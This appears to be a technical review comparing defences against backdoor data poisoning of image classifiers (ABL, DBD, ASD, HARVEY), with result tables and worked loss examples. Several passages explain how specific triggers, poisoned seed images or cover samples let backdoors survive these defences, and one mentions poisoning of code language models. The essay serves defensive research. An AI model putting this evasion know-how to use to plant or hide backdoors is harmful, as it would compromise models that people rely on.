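Li and colleagues tested ABL at a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB and a 12-class subset of ImageNet. They compared it with three defences that use clean data to repair a finished model. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the best of the three on average, used 5% of the clean data, while ABL used none.

| Dataset | Attacks | Average ASR, undefended | With NAD | With ABL | Clean accuracy, undefended | With ABL |
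|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.73% | 20.40% | 7.69% | 83.55% | 84.76% |
| GTSRB | 5 | 99.38% | 19.17% | 7.27% | 96.80% | 95.25% |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | 99.63% | 13.35% | 6.00% | 85.53% | 86.87% |

On two of the datasets, clean accuracy was higher with ABL than without any defence. Some of this gain probably comes from data augmentation, which Li and colleagues used during ABL's middle 60 epochs but not when they trained the undefended models.

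The CIFAR-10 average of 7.69% covers ten attacks with quite different results. After ABL, the success rate averaged 1.8% for seven of them. It averaged 21.5% for the other three, high enough to leave an attacker with a usable backdoor. These three rates were 16.23% for Blend, 18.46% for Dynamic and 29.81% for the composite backdoor attack (CBA), whose trigger is a mixture of ordinary features from existing classes.

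ABL was weak against Blend on all three datasets, leaving the attack with a success rate of 24.59% on GTSRB and 21.42% on the ImageNet subset. On each dataset, at least one of the repair methods did better against Blend. Li and colleagues suspect that triggers spread over the whole picture are harder to isolate and unlearn because they resemble natural variation in the background. They count SIG as this kind of trigger too, but ABL cut its success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.09%, so this can't be the full explanation.

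A separate experiment suggests that isolation is the weaker of the two steps against the Blend attack. Li and colleagues reconstructed the Blend trigger with Neural Cleanse, as they had for BadNets, and unlearned that pattern instead of isolated training samples. The attack success rate dropped to 1.17%, so the unlearning step could evidently remove the Blend backdoor when it had good examples of the trigger.

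The Dynamic attack gives every image its own trigger, so unlearning 500 of these triggers may not carry over to the rest, as it would if all the images shared one fixed patch. ABL still did much better than the repair methods against Dynamic on GTSRB, leaving an attack success rate of 6.24%, compared with 68.71% for NAD.

Li and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 while they kept the isolation rate at 1%. Undefended, the attacks succeeded every time.

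| Attack | ASR with ABL, 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% |
| Trojan | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% |
| Blend | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% |
| Dynamic | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% |

At a 50% poisoning rate, the defender unlearns 500 images and 24,500 poisoned ones remain, yet the attack success rate falls by more than 70 percentage points in every case. At 70%, ABL still works against BadNets but mostly fails against Blend and Dynamic. The weights in the objective don't explain these failures by themselves. With 34,500 poisoned images remaining, patched images contribute 0.70ℓ − ℓ = −0.30ℓ, which still favours unlearning. But this calculation assumes that isolated and remaining images have the same loss, which is least plausible when triggers vary from image to image or the isolated set contains clean samples. Li and colleagues reasonably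 add that nobody should train on a dataset that is 70% poisoned.

### Does a low success rate mean the trigger is harmless?

If the network stops classifying a patched frog as an airplane, the attack success rate falls by the same amount whether the network now calls it a bird or a frog. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class, and argue that a defence should raise it by as much as it lowers the attack success rate. Li and colleagues report only the attack success rate and clean accuracy.

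Gradient ascent can move a backdoor to another class instead of removing it. When it lowers the network's score for the target class, the cross-entropy gradient raises the scores of all other classes, each in proportion to its current probability. For a single patched frog, "frog" may already be the runner-up and take over, as the defender wants. But the isolated images share the patch, so if another class is the runner-up for many of them, the network can learn to associate the patch with that class. Zhao and colleagues call this trigger shifting and observed it in text classifiers after unlearning by gradient ascent. With only two classes it is unavoidable in principle, since raising the loss on one label lowers the loss on the other. It is unclear whether it also happened to ABL's image classifiers, which had ten or more classes.

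The demonstration log on Li and colleagues' code page shows that the patch still affected the network's predictions. After five epochs, the average loss on triggered images was 30.4, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion for the target class, airplane. A network that had never learned the patch would give an ordinary frog a far higher probability of being an airplane. The patch now counts heavily against the target class, so the network might well misclassify a real airplane that carried it. The attack success rate excludes real airplanes by definition. The logged clean accuracy percentages are all exact multiples of 1/9,000, and CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, so clean accuracy in this demonstration may have excluded airplanes too.

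Zhao and colleagues weaken the gradient ascent as unlearning progresses and add a term that keeps the model from drifting too far from a clean base model. Chapagain and colleagues replace gradient ascent with training on pairs of the same text with and without the trigger. They penalise any difference between the two outputs, so that the trigger no longer changes the output. To build the pairs, the defender must be able to insert the trigger into clean inputs. ABL isolates images that contain the trigger but doesn't identify which part of each image is the trigger, so a defender would have to reconstruct it first.

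## Why does decoupled training treat high loss as the warning sign?

ABL treats the samples with the lowest loss as suspect. The decoupling-based defence (DBD) of Huang and colleagues treats those samples as clean and drops the labels of the rest. Both can be right, because the loss measures how well a label fits what the network has learned so far. If the network has learned the patch, it predicts "airplane" for a patched frog, so the loss on that label is low. If its features capture only the pictured object, the image looks like a mislabelled frog, and the loss is high.

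Huang and colleagues tested this reversal almost directly. DBD normally starts by learning features without labels. They replaced those features with ones learned from the poisoned labels by ordinary supervised training and left the rest of DBD unchanged. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was then 100% for BadNets, 99.93% for Blend and 98.40% for WaNet, compared with less than 2% for the complete defence. Keeping the samples with low loss therefore protected the network only when the features had been learned without labels.

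A defender can also treat both high and low loss as warning signs. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compares CLIP, which was not trained on the suspect labels, with a network that was. High cross-entropy from CLIP suggests a false label, and low cross-entropy from the other network can indicate a trigger on an image with a correct label.

### Learning features without labels

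An image classifier has two parts. The backbone, which contains nearly all the layers, turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a small classifier at the end turns the features into class probabilities. Ordinary training fits both parts to the labels at the same time. DBD decouples them by first training the backbone with self-supervised learning, which takes its training task from the images themselves.

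Huang and colleagues used a method called SimCLR. It makes two altered copies of every image in a batch by randomly cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring it, then trains the network to give the two copies similar features. For copy *i* with partner *j*,

loss = −ln [ e^(s(*i*,*j*)/*τ*) / Σ e^(s(*i*,*k*)/*τ*) ]

where *s* measures the similarity of two copies' features, the sum runs over every copy *k* except *i* itself, and *τ* is a constant. This is cross-entropy again, but the "correct class" is now the partner. With 512 images in a batch, the network has to pick that partner out of 1,023 candidates.

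The formula doesn't use labels, so the network can't learn to connect the patch with "airplane" at this stage. Huang and colleagues add that the heavy cropping and recolouring damage the trigger. When they plotted the features of BadNets samples in two dimensions, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster after ordinary training but lay close to images of their true classes after SimCLR. Two other self-supervised methods, MoCo-V2 and BYOL, worked about as well in DBD, with attack success rates of at most 1.30%.

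### Which labels to believe

DBD next freezes the backbone and trains only the classifier for ten epochs on the whole training set with its labels. It then ranks the samples by loss and keeps the labels of the half with the lowest loss, which Huang and colleagues call "high-credible".

In the running example, about one in nine frogs has the patch and the label "airplane". If the features contain no trace of the patch, the classifier can't distinguish the patched frogs from the others. It then minimizes cross-entropy by giving every frog a probability of 8/9 for "frog" and 1/9 for "airplane". A clean frog has a loss of 0.12 and a patched frog has a loss of 2.20.

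With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 2,500 images, the 25,000 images that DBD kept included only 8 poisoned ones for BadNets, 6 for Blend and 38 for WaNet. High loss was also a fairly precise sign of poison within the target class, where the 375 images with the highest loss were all poisoned under BadNets and WaNet, and 98% were poisoned under Blend. Over the whole dataset, though, DBD's isolation precision is low by design. At a 5% poisoning rate, at least nine in ten of the images whose labels it drops are clean. ABL needs a small suspect group that is almost purely poisoned, whereas DBD needs a large trusted group that is almost purely clean, which doesn't require identifying the poison exactly.

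### Why symmetric cross-entropy widens the gap

To train the classifier and rank the samples, Huang and colleagues replaced ordinary cross-entropy with symmetric cross-entropy, a loss that other researchers had designed for datasets with wrong labels. It adds a second term in which the prediction and the label swap roles:

reverse cross-entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that the network gives class *k*, and *q*ₖ is 1 for the label in the dataset and 0 for every other class. Since ln 0 is infinite, the calculation replaces the zeros with a tiny number *ε*, and *C* stands for −ln *ε*. The given label contributes nothing to the sum, because ln 1 = 0. Every other class contributes *C* times its probability, and those probabilities add up to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the given label. So

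reverse cross-entropy = *C*(1 − *p*)

This can never exceed *C*, whereas −ln *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Huang and colleagues gave the ordinary term a weight of 0.1 and the reverse term a weight of 1. With *ε* = 10⁻⁴, *C* is about 9.21, and the losses are:

| Probability *p* of the given label | Cross-entropy | Reverse term | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
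| 0.1 | 2.30 | 8.29 | 8.52 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.20 | 9.89 |

A defender wants to distinguish likely labels from unlikely ones. Most of the reverse term's range covers that distinction, while most of cross-entropy's range covers the difference between unlikely and extremely unlikely labels. If we rescale each column so that the bottom row equals 1, a sample with *p* = 0.1 scores 0.33 under cross-entropy and 0.86 under the symmetric loss. When Huang and colleagues plotted similarly rescaled losses for BadNets at a 20% poisoning rate, the symmetric loss separated poisoned from clean samples much more widely than cross-entropy did.

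But a wider gap on a plot doesn't by itself change which samples DBD keeps. All three losses fall steadily as *p* rises, so for any one network they rank the samples in the same order, and the lower-loss half contains the same images. The symmetric loss can help only if training with it changes the probabilities the network assigns to the samples.

At least in the frog example, the symmetric loss separates wrong labels from correct ones more sharply than cross-entropy does. Cross-entropy pushes up the given label's score with strength 1 − *p*, which is greatest for labels that the classifier finds implausible. The reverse term pushes with strength *C* · *p*(1 − *p*), which approaches zero as *p* does. At *p* = 0.001, the push from cross-entropy is 0.999 and the push from the symmetric loss is only about 0.11. At *p* = 0.9, they are 0.1 and 0.84. The symmetric loss therefore mainly reinforces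 labels that the classifier already finds likely. Among frogs that are 8/9 "frog" and 1/9 "airplane", its minimum gives "airplane" a probability of about 0.0015 instead of 0.11, and "frog" more than 0.998 instead of 0.89. The correct label of a hard clean sample, such as a cat that looks like a dog, can also end up with a low probability, but DBD can tolerate dropping some correct labels.

The measured benefit was modest. With frozen features and a classifier trained on all labels, the symmetric loss cut the attack success rate from 12.19% to 6.24% for Blend and from 9.48% to 7.08% for WaNet, and made hardly any difference for BadNets. Two other losses designed to handle wrong labels worked about as well in the complete defence. *DeCE* (2024) applies a related idea to language models that write code. It attributes these models' attraction to poisoned data to the unbounded cross-entropy loss,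 so it limits the gradient.

### Is the reverse term enough on its own?

Zhao and Wressnegger found that the reverse term alone separates poisoned from clean samples better than the full symmetric loss, which adds the ordinary cross-entropy term. Using only the reverse term in DBD improved some results, but the attack success rates in three tests were still 8.26%, 53.25% and 96.83%.

Zhao and Wressnegger also compared the losses in HARVEY, their own defence, which splits the data at a fixed threshold. Under the WaNet attack, clean accuracy was 93.56% with the reverse term, 89.82% with the symmetric loss and 84.07% with cross-entropy. Much of the gap between the reverse term and cross-entropy may come from where the threshold falls. They set it to half of *C* for the reverse term, which separates samples at *p* = 0.5, and to 5.0 for cross-entropy, which separates them at *p* = 0.007. The practical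 advantage of the reverse term is that its range has a known midpoint, so a defender can choose a threshold without knowing which samples are poisoned.

However, the value of that midpoint is unclear. Zhao and Wressnegger give *ε* as 10⁻⁵, which makes *C* about 11.51 and half of it 5.76, but they give the threshold as 4.6052, which is half of *C* when *ε* is 10⁻⁴. If they applied 4.6052 to a loss with the larger *C*, the split came at *p* = 0.6 instead of 0.5. That would move some borderline samples across the split, but it wouldn't affect the argument for the reverse term or a defence that only ranks samples by that term.

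### Fine-tuning without the suspect labels

The frozen features keep the backdoor weak, but they also limit accuracy. A classifier trained on top of them reached 82.34% clean accuracy under BadNets, compared with 94.92% for an undefended network. DBD therefore finishes by unfreezing the whole network and training it with semi-supervised learning, using the credible half of the samples with their labels and the other images without labels.

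Huang and colleagues used a method called MixMatch, which has the network guess a label for each unlabelled image and then trains it to agree with the guess. It also blends pairs of images and their labels. The total is

cross-entropy on labelled images + *λ* · squared difference from the guesses on unlabelled images

with *λ* = 15 on CIFAR-10. For a patched frog without its label, the network's guess will probably be "frog", since the features place the image among frogs. Training on that guess teaches the network to ignore the patch but keep the frog's features, which ABL's unlearning can damage.

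This step raised clean accuracy under BadNets to 92.41% and lowered the attack success rate from 5.12% to 0.96%. When Huang and colleagues instead discarded the suspect images and retrained only the classifier on the credible half, accuracy fell to 78.94%. DBD also recalculates the losses and chooses a new credible half after every epoch of fine-tuning, so an early mistake may be corrected later.

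### Strong results, then failures

In the original tests at a 5% poisoning rate, DBD reduced the success rates of the BadNets, Blend and WaNet attacks from at least 90% to at most 1.73% on CIFAR-10 and a 30-class subset of ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and changed by about one point or less on the ImageNet subset. On a face dataset, no attack succeeded more than 0.17% of the time. Huang and colleagues also report that DBD held up at a 20% poisoning rate and stopped a label-consistent attack, even though correctly labeled samples should give little reason for high loss. The main drawback seemed to be the extra computation, since SimCLR needs roughly four times as much as ordinary training.

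Huang and colleagues also tested DBD against a trigger designed to defeat it. The attacker could alter the entire image and optimised the pattern so that poisoned images would cluster together in self-supervised features. This attack succeeded 99.70% of the time without a defence and 1.02% of the time with DBD. Huang and colleagues suspect it failed because the trigger was too closely fitted to the attacker's own copy of the backbone.

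In later tests, some standard attacks defeated DBD. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao et al.) tested it on 18 combinations of attack and dataset, mostly at a 5% poisoning rate. The attack success rate was below 1% in 13 of them but at least 99.9% in four: Dynamic on CIFAR-10, Dynamic and Blend on GTSRB, and Blend on an ImageNet subset. *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (Chen, Wu and Wang, 2022) reported worse results at a 10% poisoning rate. Wu also co-wrote the DBD paper, which makes a careless reimplementation less likely.

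The attack success rates with DBD on CIFAR-10, all for the same type of network (ResNet-18), differ widely between papers:

| Tests by | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Trojan | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 5% | 0.96% | 1.73% | 0.39% | – | – |
| Gao and colleagues | 5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0% | – | 100% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | 10% | 14.65% | 99.91% | 15.27% | 99.99% | 83.23% |
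| Chen, Wu and Wang | 10% | 100% | 100% | – | 100% | – |

The poisoning rate probably explains some of this, since the two groups that used 5% agree closely on the three attacks they share. But it can't easily explain all of it if DBD really works at 20%, and it doesn't explain why the last two groups got such different results for BadNets at the same rate.

### How the trigger gets back in

Gao and colleagues blame the step that trains the classifier on frozen features, because it uses every label, including the poisoned ones, and so risks implanting the backdoor. This can only be part of the explanation, because a classifier can't connect a trigger with "airplane" unless the features already respond to the trigger.

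A network can evidently learn some triggers without labels. Chen, Wu and Wang trained a backbone with SimCLR and then a classifier on all the labels, without filtering or fine-tuning. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.60% for BadNets and 5.24% for Trojan, but over 99.9% for both versions of Blend. SimCLR trains the network to match two randomly cropped copies of each image, and cropping often removes a small corner patch from one of them. A pattern spread over the whole picture survives in both copies, and because 90% of the other images don't have it, it helps the network match them, so training favors learning it. The classifier then only has to link the pattern to the target label, after which the poisoned samples have low loss again.

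The BadNets and Trojan results need a different explanation. In the same paper, both attacks succeeded 100% of the time against the complete DBD, which did far worse than the simple classifier on frozen features. If the two backbones were comparable, the network must have learned these backdoors during fine-tuning. Chen, Wu and Wang suspect that the symmetric loss failed to separate poisoned samples from clean ones, which would have left poisoned images in the credible half with their labels intact. Repeated filtering could then admit more poisoned images, because their loss also falls as the unfrozen network learns the trigger.

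Which images are poisoned may also matter. Zhao and Wressnegger drew theirs from all ten classes, so about 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images showed the target class. Those images had correct labels and low loss, and DBD kept them. In total, about 730 poisoned images remained in the credible half under BadNets, compared with 8 in the original test. Zhao and Wressnegger point to these target-class images as one way the network could relearn the backdoor.

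DBD's filter failed most completely on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images. With 10% of the set poisoned, the half that DBD kept as credible would be 20% poisoned if it contained every poisoned image. Zhao and Wressnegger measured 19.2% to 19.9% for the five dirty-label attacks, and each attack then succeeded every time. Keeping the other half instead would have removed more than 99% of the BadNets poison.

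Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to the difficulty of learning ordinary features on that dataset, which leaves the losses on clean and poisoned samples mixed together. Mixing alone would put about half of the poison in each group, so something must also have lowered the loss on the poisoned samples. Label frequency is one possible cause. The attack gives the target label to about 10,000 extra images, while every other class has only about 450 left. A classifier that had learned only how common each label is would give the target label a probability of about 0.10 and any other label about 0.0045. The cross-entropy would then be about 2.3 for poisoned images and 5.4 for nearly all clean ones, so poisoned samples could have the lowest loss before the network had learned the trigger.

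## How does adaptive splitting tell poisoned samples from hard clean ones?

High loss alone can't separate poisoned samples from hard clean ones. A network that hasn't learned the trigger might give "airplane" a probability of 0.02 for a patched frog, and "cat" a probability of 0.05 for a cat that looks like a dog. DBD drops both labels, so it loses the correct labels of the hardest clean samples, which the network is least able to predict without labels.

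In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao and colleagues designed adaptive splitting (ASD) to recover those labels. Like DBD, it begins by treating low-loss samples as clean. In its last stage, it also tests how quickly a network fits each sample.

### Two pools

Gao and colleagues describe ABL, DBD and their own defence as ways of splitting the training set into a clean pool of samples whose labels the defender trusts and a polluted pool of all the rest, whether poisoned or not. The defences differ in how they make the first split, whether they revise it, and what they do with the polluted pool.

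| Defence | First split | Later changes to the pools | Use of the polluted pool | Tries to recover hard clean samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Fast, from the loss early in training | None | Unlearns it | No |
| DBD | Slow, after self-supervised learning | New split every epoch | Trains on the images without their labels | No |
| ASD | Fast, from a few trusted images | New split every epoch | Trains on the images without their labels | Yes |

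ABL fits this scheme awkwardly, because its polluted pool is only the isolated 1% and its "clean" pool still contains most of the poison. The scheme suits DBD and ASD better, since both are designed to produce a clean pool with almost no poison.

### From 100 trusted images to half the dataset

DBD needs a long self-supervised phase because it starts without any trusted labels. For ASD, the defender supplies ten images per class that they know are clean, which makes 100 "seed" images on CIFAR-10. At first, the clean pool contains only these seeds, and the polluted pool contains the whole training set without labels. The network trains on both pools with MixMatch, the semi-supervised method from DBD's final stage. None of the labelled images has the patch, so the network can't learn from their labels to connect the patch with "airplane".

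ASD then enlarges the clean pool by ten images per class every five epochs. It selects the images with the lowest loss in their class, using the same symmetric cross-entropy as DBD. After 60 epochs, the pool has about 1,300 images, less than 3% of the training set. ASD repeats the selection every epoch, so a poisoned image that gets in can drop out again, but the seeds stay permanently. Gao and colleagues select class by class at this stage because such a small pool could easily become unbalanced, and the network's performance might then collapse.

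From epoch 60 to epoch 90, ASD ranks the whole dataset together and treats the half with the lowest loss as clean, regardless of class. In the running example, 10,000 images are labelled "airplane", but 5,000 of them are patched images of other things. If ASD took half of each class at this stage, it would have to pick all 5,000 real airplanes to avoid picking a patched image. Any real airplane with a high loss would lose its place to a patched image with a lower one. Ranking all classes together lets ASD take fewer images from the target class than from the others.

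The split leaves out the clean samples with the highest loss. The example has 45,000 clean images but only 25,000 places, so at least 20,000 correct labels go unused. When Gao and colleagues plotted the losses at this point under the BadNets attack, most clean samples had a loss near zero, but some had losses as high as those of the poisoned samples. Without its third stage, ASD reached a clean accuracy of only about 80% on CIFAR-10, well below that of an undefended network.

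The missing labels are probably not the only cause of that shortfall, because DBD also uses only half of the labels and loses much less accuracy. DBD's network trains for much longer, including the self-supervised phase. A network trained for less time learns less about each class from the images alone, so it may depend more on the labels of unusual examples.

### The meta-split

In the last stage, from epoch 90 to epoch 120, ASD makes a temporary copy of the network every epoch. The copy trains for one epoch on the entire dataset with all its labels, including the false ones, and ASD uses ordinary cross-entropy for this step. Only the last three layers of the copy change. ASD then calculates, for every sample,

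loss reduction = loss on the original network − loss on the copy

and fills the clean pool with the samples that have the smallest reduction. Gao and colleagues call this the meta-split, after meta-learning, a field whose methods often take a trial training step and use the result to guide the real training. The copy learns the backdoor, but ASD discards it after the split, and the original network continues to train on the new pools.

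Three invented samples show what the comparison adds. The losses are symmetric cross-entropy, with the same constants as in the worked figures for DBD.

| Sample | Probability of its label, original | Probability of its label, copy | Loss, original | Loss, copy | Loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean: an ordinary truck, labelled "truck" | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| Hard clean: a dog-like cat, labelled "cat" | 0.05 | 0.08 | 9.05 | 8.73 | 0.32 |
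| Poisoned: a patched frog, labelled "airplane" | 0.02 | 0.97 | 9.42 | 0.28 | 9.14 |

On the original network, the poisoned frog has a high loss, like the hard cat. On the copy, its loss is as low as the easy truck's. A defender who saw only one of the two networks would confuse the frog with a clean sample, but the frog is the only one of the three whose loss falls sharply from the original to the copy. The truck's loss was already low, and in one epoch of training the copy learned too little about cats that look like dogs to reduce the cat's loss much. The copy could fit the frog by learning a single rule about the patch, which thousands of other images in the same epoch also followed.

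The first two stages of ASD use the level of the loss. The meta-split uses the speed of fitting, which makes it closer to ABL than to DBD. ABL tests for fast fitting in a network trained from scratch, which fits both poisoned and easy clean samples early, so ABL can confuse the two. ASD applies the test to a network that has already fitted the easy clean samples, so their loss can hardly fall any further.

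Gao and colleagues observed this pattern under the BadNets attack. After the copy's single epoch, losses had dropped to about zero on poisoned samples, much further than on hard clean samples. This is somewhat surprising because *Secure Transfer Learning* found that BadNets samples are no longer fitted faster than clean ones when a classifier trains on top of features learned from clean data. Two differences may explain the result. The meta-split has to separate poisoned samples only from the clean ones that are still hard for the network, not from clean samples on average. The earlier layers have also trained on the patched images, though without their labels, so they may already respond to the patch.

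The meta-split depends on two conditions. First, the original network must not have learned the trigger. If it has, the patched frog might have a loss of 0.3 on the original and 0.2 on the copy, and the reduction of 0.1 would put it in the clean pool. Second, the copy must learn the trigger within one epoch. If the frog's loss falls only from 9.42 to 9.1, its reduction is the same as the cat's. An attacker who can slow the fitting can therefore also weaken this test.

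### Does the clean pool get bigger?

An independent test suggests that the clean pool still contains about half the dataset after the meta-split. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran ASD on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger on 5% of the images. ASD flagged all of the poisoned images, to the nearest percentage point, and 47% of the clean ones, which together make up about half of the training set. In their other tests on CIFAR-10, the share of poisoned images flagged varied widely, but the share of clean images flagged was always between 47% and 51%.

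A false positive rate near 50% therefore follows mostly from the size of the pool and doesn't mean the ranking is poor. If these figures describe the final split, the meta-split doesn't add many labels overall, but it lets hard clean samples enter the pool in place of other clean samples. This helps the network because it can guess the label of an ordinary truck correctly and learn from its own guess, but it would probably guess "dog" for the dog-like cat.

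### Results on six attacks

Gao and colleagues tested ASD with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a subset of ImageNet. The attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Dynamic, the label-consistent attack, and Refool, which adds what looks like a reflection to each image. The label-consistent attack altered 25% of the target class, which is 2.5% of CIFAR-10. The other five attacks had a poisoning rate of 5%.

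On CIFAR-10, ASD cut the average attack success rate to 1.1% with a clean accuracy of 93.3%. The third stage thus recovered about 13 percentage points of accuracy without the network learning the backdoor. ASD also stopped the Dynamic attack, which had defeated DBD in the same tests.

The comparison favored some of the methods ASD was tested against. ABL and two methods that repair finished models are sensitive to their settings, so Gao and colleagues tried many combinations and reported the best results. A real defender can't measure the attack success rate and so couldn't choose settings this way, which means ABL would probably do worse in practice than in these tests. The two repair methods also had 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, while ASD had 100 seeds.

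A later test confirmed most of the CIFAR-10 results but found ASD less reliable. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, ran ASD five times against each of eight attacks. Average clean accuracy was 93.2%, almost the same as in the original tests, but the average attack success rate was 8.8%.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Average ASR with ASD | Standard deviation over five runs |
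|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 1.30% | 0.90 |
| BadNets | 1.39% | 0.52 |
| Dynamic | 2.25% | 1.03 |
| Blend | 5.50% | 1.78 |
| WaNet | 17.29% | 21.24 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 34.84% | 6.99 |

The result for WaNet is the most worrying, because Gao and colleagues had used WaNet to illustrate how clearly ASD separates the losses of clean and poisoned samples. The attack success rate averaged 17.29% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Since the rate can't go below zero, at least one run must have ended above 35%. ASD may work well on one run and leave a usable backdoor on the next, and a defender without the trigger has no direct way to tell which happened.

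WaNet and Adaptive-Blend may have done best because both can use cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Guo and colleagues point out that poisoned samples train the network to connect the trigger with the target class, while cover samples train it to ignore the trigger. The copy in the meta-split would then learn the backdoor more slowly, so the losses on poisoned samples would fall less in a single epoch.

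### How long the defences take

ASD was designed partly to run faster than DBD. Gao and colleagues timed three defences on CIFAR-10 and found that ASD was much faster than DBD, but when Guo and colleagues did the same, ASD was only slightly faster.

| Method | Time measured by Gao and colleagues | Time measured by Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 3.8 hours |
| ABL | 3,200 seconds (0.9 hours) | 4.6 hours |
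| ASD | 9,990 seconds (2.8 hours) | 8.4 hours |
| DBD | 45,850 seconds (12.7 hours) | 9.2 hours |

The absolute times depend on the hardware, so the ratios are more informative. DBD took 4.6 times as long as ASD in the first set of measurements, but only 1.1 times as long in the second. The first ratio seems more plausible, given that Guo and colleagues ran DBD's self-supervised phase for 1,000 epochs and ASD for 120 epochs in total. But an epoch of ASD takes a lot of computation, because it computes the loss on every sample to split the data, and in the last stage it also trains a copy of the network on the whole dataset.

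Both groups found ABL faster than ASD, one by a factor of 3.1 and the other by 1.8. Compared with ordinary training, ABL took about a fifth longer and ASD took 2.2 times as long. A few extra hours may not matter to a defender training one small classifier, but the same relative slowdown would matter a great deal for a large model.

### What if the trusted images are poisoned?

ASD depends on its seeds, so Gao and colleagues tested what happens when some of them are poisoned. With four poisoned seeds, the attack success rate was 99.9% for Blend and 98.9% for the label-consistent attack, about as high as without a defence.

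ASD is so sensitive because poisoned seeds undermine all three stages. Poisoned samples carry the target label, so the four poisoned seeds would be among that class's ten, and seeds never leave the clean pool. For the first few epochs, 40% of the labelled examples of the target class would have the trigger. The network learns to associate the trigger with the target label and gives other poisoned samples a low loss. ASD then adds those samples to the pool, where they strengthen the backdoor. By the last stage, the losses on poisoned samples are already too low to fall much, so the meta-split can't detect them either.

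How likely this is depends on how the defender gets the seeds. Taking ten images per class at random from the suspect dataset is risky. If an attacker has altered a quarter of the target class, as in the tests of the label-consistent attack, there is about a 22% chance that at least four of that class's ten seeds are poisoned. The defender could check 100 images by eye, but under a clean-label attack they would have to notice the trigger itself.

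Seeds from a separate, trusted source avoid the problem. Gao and colleagues also describe a version of ASD that takes its seeds from another well-known dataset, so the defender doesn't have to verify any images in the suspect one. This is practical for everyday objects such as trucks and cats, which many public datasets include. It would be harder for a specialised task, such as classifying defects in one factory's products, where the suspect dataset may be the only source of labelled examples.

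## What improves on a single loss threshold?

ASD's last stage sorts samples with the help of a copy of the network that has learned the backdoor. HARVEY, Zhao and Wressnegger's defence, relies throughout on such a reference model, an auxiliary network that the defender trains only to sort samples and then discards. HARVEY's reference model learns the trigger and as little else as possible, whereas DBD and the early stages of ASD sort with a network that has learned the ordinary task but not the trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a network like HARVEY's is much easier to get, because networks usually learn a trigger more easily than they learn to recognise objects.

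### Training a network to learn only the backdoor

In the running example, 5,000 of the 50,000 images have the patch. HARVEY sorts them in four stages:

1. An ordinary network trains on the whole set for 20 epochs. The 25,000 images with the lowest loss become suspects, and the other 25,000 count as clean for now. HARVEY then discards this network.
2. A new reference model trains on the suspects for ten epochs and unlearns the presumed clean images for one epoch. HARVEY uses it to split all 50,000 images again and picks new suspects. It repeats this for 20 rounds.
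3. HARVEY checks the final suspects against the reference model from the first round and returns some of them to the clean pool.
4. A fresh network trains on the clean pool for 100 epochs in the ordinary way.

The first split is crude, but it only has to make the poison more concentrated. If all 5,000 patched images are among the 25,000 suspects, their share rises from 10% to 20%. Networks fit a trigger faster at higher poisoning rates, so a network trained on the suspects separates the patched images from the clean ones more clearly than the first network did.

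The unlearning epoch widens the gap further by raising the loss on presumed clean images. The reference model gets worse at recognising frogs and trucks but still links the patch with "airplane". HARVEY then splits the whole set at the midpoint of the reverse cross-entropy and takes the lower-loss half of the low-loss group as the next set of suspects. When Zhao and Wressnegger left out the unlearning, the final network's clean accuracy fell from 93.11% to 80.92% under the Dynamic attack and from 93.56% to 80.89% under WaNet, because the reference model had learned too much about clean images and HARVEY discarded many of them along with the poison.

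HARVEY trains on suspects using ABL's local gradient ascent, but lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 to stop the model from fitting the remaining clean suspects too closely. At 0.02, the model learned the Dynamic and WaNet triggers less well, and the next unlearning step moved some samples with those triggers into the clean pool. The unlearning step's weight is also 0.01, and raising it to 0.015 or more reduced accuracy or spoiled the split. A defender without the trigger would have trouble noticing such a failure.

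By the last round, the reference model is so biased towards the backdoor that it also gives a low loss to most clean images of the target class. It predicts "airplane" so readily that the loss on a real airplane is little help in telling whether the image has the patch. If HARVEY discarded all the suspects at this point, the final network would be trained on hardly any airplanes. The model from the first round is less biased and still gives most real airplanes a high loss, so HARVEY uses it to choose which suspects to return. Zhao and Wressnegger call this step meta-splitting, but it uses the loss on one model, while ASD's meta-split uses the change in loss between two.

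### How HARVEY compares with other defences

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with four defences that also need no trusted images, including ABL, DBD and D-ST. Chen, Wu and Wang, who also ran some of the tests in which DBD failed, proposed D-ST. It sorts images by how sensitive the network is to transformations of them, because this sensitivity tends to be higher for poisoned images.

The fourth is CBD (Zhang et al., 2023), which also trains a backdoored network on purpose, using the whole dataset for a few epochs so that the network learns mainly the backdoor. It then trains a second network and pushes it to be as statistically independent of the first as possible, rather than using the first to sort samples.

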